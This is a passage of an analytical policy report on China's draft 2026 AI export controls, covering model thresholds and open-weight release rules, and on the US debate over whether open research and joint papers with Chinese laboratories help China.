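AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports the distinction between overseas deployment and access through an interface. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep the technology itself in China, because a foreign customer who sends questions to a Chinese server never receives the weights.

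The treatment of open release is harder to justify on those grounds. A developer that installs a restricted model on a foreign bank's servers may have to wait for a decision on its licence. If it publishes the same weights openly, it gets a licence on filing, and the bank can then download them. A developer could use this route to avoid review, unless the ministries close it in the final text. The ministries seem to have accepted this weakness to protect open source, which the spokesperson said they wanted to support. The legal experts' scheme in May would have required a security review for advanced open models.

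### Which models would be restricted

The draft annex has three tests for restricted models. Two are thresholds, one of 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) used in training and one of two trillion parameters. The third depends on a model's place in a performance ranking.

Developers can estimate compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations needed for each active weight per training token. Predicting the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more.

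The Shanghai Innovation Institute trained Nex N3 on 15.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 13 billion × 15.8 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about one-eightieth of the threshold. The estimate leaves out any later training to make the model follow instructions, which would have to be enormous to bring the total up to the threshold. With 266 billion parameters, Nex N3 is also far below two trillion.

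Intern-S1-Pro comes closer on size, at half the limit, but not on compute. With 22 billion active parameters, it would need about 760 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 20 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Intern-S1 builds on Qwen3, but even if the ministries counted the compute used to train both models, the total would be about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still nearly 20 times too small.

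Sputnik's *Kimi K3模型跻身全球前列，中国以"开源"重塑全球AI竞争格局* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open model at the time, so it exceeds the parameter line by 40 per cent. However, it may well be below the compute line. If it used 5 per cent of its weights for each token, about the same share as Nex N3, Moonshot would have had to train it on roughly 120 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

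The two numerical tests would almost coincide for a model that uses all its weights for every token. With two trillion parameters, it would reach the compute line after about 8 trillion tokens, a modest amount by current standards. But most of the largest Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which meet the parameter test much more easily than the compute test. How many models the rules cover therefore depends heavily on how the ministries combine the tests. Kimi K3 is restricted on size alone if meeting one test is enough, but if a model has to meet all of them, few open models would be restricted, and perhaps none from a state-backed laboratory.

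A ranking test adjusts as the field advances, while a fixed number can become obsolete when developers find more efficient methods. But a ranking test makes planning harder, because a laboratory may not know before testing whether its model will rank high enough. Kimi K3 would be a strong candidate under a ranking test too. In the results Sputnik reports, only two closed American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had better overall scores.

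### The outright bans

The bans could matter more to public laboratories than the thresholds do. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists one on large models trained on China's "core data" and another on high-performance agents made specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the same bans and also names design technology for stacked AI chips. Since nobody may export a prohibited technology, the automatic licence for open-sourcing probably does not cover any of these.

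Core data is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law and includes data related to national security. A start-up that trains on web pages is unlikely to have any. A state-backed laboratory may work with ministries, hospitals or large research facilities, and the 2026 project guide calls for some teams to contribute "private scientific data" for training models. Private data is not necessarily core data, but a laboratory that uses such collections would have to know how the state classifies each one before publishing the resulting weights. This could give public laboratories a reason to release less than companies do, even though the laboratories' models are smaller.

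The ministries also propose to ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and to restrict AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model can do some of both. The spokesperson said most of the draft entries have specific technical criteria, which may separate specialised tools from general models. That boundary will be harder to maintain as general models become better at hacking. Webster thought their growing hacking ability might also turn officials against open release.

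### Releases under the interim rules

On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another private developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, but the process only requires developers to register. The report shows that companies treated an open release as an export they had to register, and that they could register within six days.

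Large releases also continued. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called it the open model with the most parameters in the world, presented the release as a national success, and cited an official count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. The newspaper would probably not celebrate a release that the ministries were about to forbid.

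State-backed laboratories must also follow the interim rules, because the registration duty applies to technology exporters generally and the announcement makes no exception for public institutes. Under the two numerical tests, however, the Shanghai Innovation Institute would not have needed to register Nex N3. By early December there was no sign of a final catalogue, so the registration duty remained in force and the automatic licence was still a proposal.

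## The Western concern that open public research helps a rival

While Chinese officials debated in 2026 whether open models gave too much away, Americans were having a similar debate about whether openness was helping China. The American debate mixes up three claims. The oldest is that American research and open weights speed up the work of Chinese laboratories. Members of Congress also say that scientists who work with Chinese state-backed laboratories end up helping China's military or police. More recently, analysts have argued that China gains from its own openness, because free models win users and set standards. Much of the evidence concerns companies rather than publicly funded laboratories, and much of it shows only that a rival had access to something, not that the rival gained from it, which is harder to prove.

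### American research and weights in Chinese hands

The worry about open research goes back to the Cold War. In 1985 the Reagan administration responded with a directive, NSDD-189, which drew on a study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel found that a significant amount of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication were a minor source. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research, meaning work that scientists would ordinarily publish, stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government needs to control a piece of research, it should classify it. The Pentagon later repeated this rule in its own guidance, according to the Federation of American Scientists. NSDD-189 also warned that "a more significant problem" could develop as universities, government and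 industry grew closer.

NSDD-189 concerns research results, whereas a company's flagship model is a commercial product that the company may publish or keep. The directive therefore doesn't settle what to do about open weights. The best-known case of Chinese military researchers using an American release involves a commercial product, Meta's Llama, and no public research money.

Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six researchers had taken a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, then about a year old, and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers called the model ChatBIT and intended it for gathering and processing intelligence, and possibly later for command decisions.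 They wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone was using it.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers need far less data to adapt a finished model than to train a new one. Llama was useful to these researchers because Meta had already done the expensive initial training. Pineau made a stronger point when she asked what new capabilities they had achieved. Fortune (2024) was also sceptical, because the Llama version they used was far behind the most advanced models.

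Pomfret and Pang found two similar papers. In one, researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming, and the other described a use in policing. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had little means of enforcing the ban after publishing the weights. All three papers show that the researchers had access to Llama, but not that it gave the Chinese army or police anything they could not have had from a Chinese model. That claim became harder to make as Chinese open models improved, and by the summer of 2026 a Chinese officer could download Moonshot's Kimi K3 as easily as anyone else.

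The claim is stronger when it concerns Chinese companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) was written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It cites reports that Meta would keep its next flagship model closed, partly because the company feared that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories had used its Llama models to speed up their own work. The paper lists DeepSeek's R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, as built on Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 model. It used Llama and Qwen only as starting points for smaller models, which it trained to imitate R1.

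Keeping a model's weights private blocks only one of the ways a rival can benefit from it. In September 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of copying closed models through their outputs, a technique called distillation. The copier sends a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which doesn't require the weights. If the accusation is right, Meta could have kept Llama's weights private and still lost some of the model's value to competitors. It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copied answers rather than their own research.

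The accusation did not concern state-backed laboratories. Shanghai AI Laboratory did use closed models' answers in training Intern-S1, but those models may not have been American. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, a commentary from Risky Business' cybersecurity newsletter, supports laws that would let the leading American developers fight distillation together. Such laws would target distillation, which is possible even when developers publish nothing, but would do nothing about published research.

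### BAAI and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List on 25 March 2025. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, gives the same reasons for listing BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. It states that the two organisations acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation, and that they developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes".

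The bureau does not name a model, a purchase or a military customer. It describes the two organisations together, so a reader cannot tell whether it thinks BAAI worked on the chips, the models or both. It did not need to publish more. A committee of officials from several departments can list an organisation by majority vote if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe the organisation poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. The officials may well have better evidence than they released, but outsiders cannot assess it.

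BAAI demanded that Washington reverse the decision. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports its reply that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international talks on AI safety. In ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, BAAI calls itself a "private non-profit" research institution, although it is state-backed. Much of its work is publicly accessible, but that does not answer the charge, because a laboratory can publish most of its models and still do some work for the army, which can also download the published models.

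The listing mainly makes it harder for BAAI to buy chips and has little effect on open research. Suppliers need a licence to send BAAI anything that American export rules cover, including some foreign-made products, and the bureau refuses by default. But the rules generally don't cover published research and software, so BAAI can still read American papers and download American open models, and Americans can still download BGE.

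### What counts of joint papers can prove

Concern about joint research with China is much older than these laboratories. In 1999 a congressional inquiry, the Cox Report, concluded that China was acquiring military technology through academic as well as commercial channels. The main advocate of this view today is the Republican-led House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's *Fox in the Henhouse*, from September 2025, covers research funded by the Pentagon, and its *Containment Breach* covers the Energy Department.

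For the Pentagon report, the staff identified papers that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved a Chinese institution. They then checked the institutions and co-authors for links to the defence industry, the army or the security services, mainly using Chinese-language sources. They did not need to show that a paper itself had a military use.

*Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a study by the consultancy Strategy Risks, covers two state-backed AI laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), which is separate from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The two have written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025). NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* gives their total as 11,000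 papers, so a little over a quarter had a foreign co-author.

| Papers | Period | Joint papers | With defence-linked Chinese partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon-funded, with a Chinese partner | June 2023 to June 2025 | about 1,400 | over 700 |
| Energy Department-funded, with a Chinese partner | June 2023 to June 2025 | about 4,350 | about 2,200 |
| Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI, with an overseas co-author | 2020 to August 2025 | about 3,000 | no figure |

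These figures are good evidence that joint work was common and that American agencies did not stop it when the partner had military ties. They are much weaker evidence of what China gained, because the committee counts a paper written at a defence-linked university whatever its subject. That category covers every university that China's defence-industry agency helps to run, including large general universities such as Shanghai Jiao Tong.

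The funding is also hard to trace. The Pentagon report counts over 300 grants, while an Associated Press story in The Republic, *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*, gives about 700, worth more than $2.5 billion. Many Energy Department papers cite only a national laboratory's contract, which may be worth billions and cover buildings and equipment as well as research. The committee complains that this hides how much support a paper received. It also makes the committee's own count harder to interpret.

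*Fox in the Henhouse* cites two papers on neural mechanisms that Peng Cheng Laboratory published in 2025 with researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. The US Air Force's research office and two civilian science agencies supported the work. The committee points out that Peng Cheng runs a "cyber range", a practice network for attack and defence exercises, and that its partners include the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. These are reasonable grounds for caution about the laboratory, but the committee does not connect the two papers to the cyber range or to any military project.

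The Strategy Risks study has a similar weakness. The 3,000 papers include any with an overseas co-author, regardless of who funded the work. For SAIRI, the Human Rights Foundation lists 17 acknowledgements of American government funding, 13 of them to the National Science Foundation (NSF). It warns that medical imaging techniques "can be extended" to identifying people on a large scale, a possible rather than a known use. Another of its examples, a tracking system called AlphaTracker, appears to be the program neuroscientists published under that name to track unmarked laboratory mice.

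The concern about SAIRI itself is better supported. Its director came from the state electronics company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab works with six military institutes, but it depends little on foreign money. Its provincial government has given it at least $1.25 billion, while British public funders spent $13 million on the University of Bath programme that listed the lab as a partner.

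Some of the committee's cases show more than access to research, though they concern materials and weapons rather than AI. The committee obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering about a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. The documents credit the partnership with "leading China to develop new materials and technologies" for weapons and equipment. Chinese officials may have exaggerated the benefit, but the documents are still evidence that China benefited, which the paper counts do not provide.

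An older case at Duke University suggests how such a transfer can happen. In 2006, a laboratory there used Air Force money to build a device that could hide objects from microwaves. A Chinese doctoral student encouraged the laboratory to work with one in China and allegedly passed on proprietary research. By 2009 he had published advanced results with the Chinese group, and Duke had lost the chance to publish its own findings first. The damage came from access to work that Duke had not yet made public.

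*Research Security for America's Future in Space*, the committee's 2026 report on NASA, argues that research partners exchange data, early findings and practical skill that never appear in the published paper. This is the committee's best answer to the objection that a Chinese co-author makes little difference if American scientists publish their results anyway. The argument is plausible, especially for laboratory techniques that people learn by watching. It is less persuasive for a model released with its weights and training code, because the release already contains much of what a visitor would learn. The committee accepts that physics papers with hundreds of authors reveal little about who worked with whom, and that some of the roughly 2,000 NASA papers it found only used the agency's public data.

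In another report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also rejects the principle behind NSDD-189, arguing that calling research "fundamental" only makes it "more easily exploitable". American universities reply that a broad ban would do more harm than good. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, wrote in a letter opposing a bill by the committee's chairman that existing safeguards were working. It added that Americans gain more from collaboration, including with China in fields such as global health, than they would from cutting all ties. Neither side has estimated how much the United States would lose.

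The American Institute of Physics reports that the final defence act for 2026 left out two broad bans but extended for a year a measure that discourages joint fundamental research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions. The NSF went further on 8 July 2026, when it announced a policy that will bar the use of its funds for work with any organisation on any of 12 government lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. One of these is the Entity List, which includes BAAI. *Science*, as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, reported that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions. A bill before the U.S. Congress would apply a similar rule to all federally funded research.

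*NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, objected to the new policy. But the policy restricts who may work together and does not stop scientists from publishing their findings. A researcher at BAAI will be unable to join an NSF project but will still be able to read its papers, so the policy leaves the publishing rule in NSDD-189 in place.

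### What China gains from its own openness

In *Two Loops*, Luong reverses the older concern, arguing that the danger to the United States is that China gives its models away and benefits from doing so. The argument depends on two cycles that reinforce each other. In the digital cycle, a developer publishes a model, others adapt and improve it, and the next developer starts from a better base. In the physical cycle, factories and robot makers use small versions of these models and collect data from their work. That data improves the models, which makes them useful in more factories.

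Luong gives good figures for the digital cycle. The research group Epoch AI counted 32 open Chinese models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025. Adapted versions are better evidence of use than downloads, and by the end of that year developers had uploaded more than 100,000 of them for Alibaba's Qwen, more than for any Western model family.

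Luong also gives the main evidence on the other side. RAND, an American research institute, found that American services received 93 per cent of worldwide visits to the leading chatbot sites in August 2025, the month China took the lead in downloads. In December ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million. Web traffic misses companies that run Qwen on their own servers, and download counts include developers who download Qwen and then abandon it. By the end of 2025, Chinese openness had clearly won over developers but had not yet brought Chinese companies a comparable share of the public.

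The evidence for the physical cycle is thinner. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI used data from high-definition cameras to improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repairs by 20 per cent and saved more than a million yuan a year. The gain is real but modest, and the example does not show that the factory used an open model or that its data improved anyone else's model. Factories have good reason to keep such data to themselves, and Luong quotes a founder of Z.ai who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". A German or Mexican manufacturer can download the same models, so any lasting advantage would come more from China's factories and how they share data than from the models being open.

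Luong also fears that Chinese models will become the default starting point for developers everywhere, which would let China shape technical standards. The paper cites China's long record of promoting open technology as evidence. But most of its examples, such as Red Flag Linux and the code-sharing site Gitee, were Chinese substitutes for Western products, meant mainly for domestic use. They are better evidence that China wanted to rely less on foreign technology than that it could make other countries rely on Chinese technology. The download figures support the fear better, and a company that builds its products around Qwen may find it costly to switch.

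Foreign users benefit in the meantime. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service because it is cheap and good enough. Luong also repeats an American investor's rough estimate that 80 per cent of US start-ups build on Chinese models, but the investor seems to have meant 80 per cent of those using open models, which would make the share of all start-ups much smaller. But the US standards institute found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyberattack than comparable American ones, and Chinese models may censor political subjects.

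American policy has also moved towards openness. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes open models as critical to keeping the American lead in innovation, and OpenAI released two open-weight models the following month. This is hard to reconcile with the view that open weights mainly help a rival. If China can win users by giving models away, American developers can too, though Chinese laboratories could also download whatever they release. Luong accepts this in proposals that include government work on technical standards and possible reciprocity rules for models on American sites, since Chinese developers benefit from foreign users' improvements while Chinese law restricts the export of data.

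*Two Loops* discusses state-backed laboratories only briefly. Luong mentions BAAI's open datasets as a response to the shortage of training data, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVLA-M1, a model for controlling robots. The laboratory adapted InternVLA-M1 from a small Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had licensed for research only, so a factory would have needed Alibaba's permission to use InternVLA-M1 commercially.
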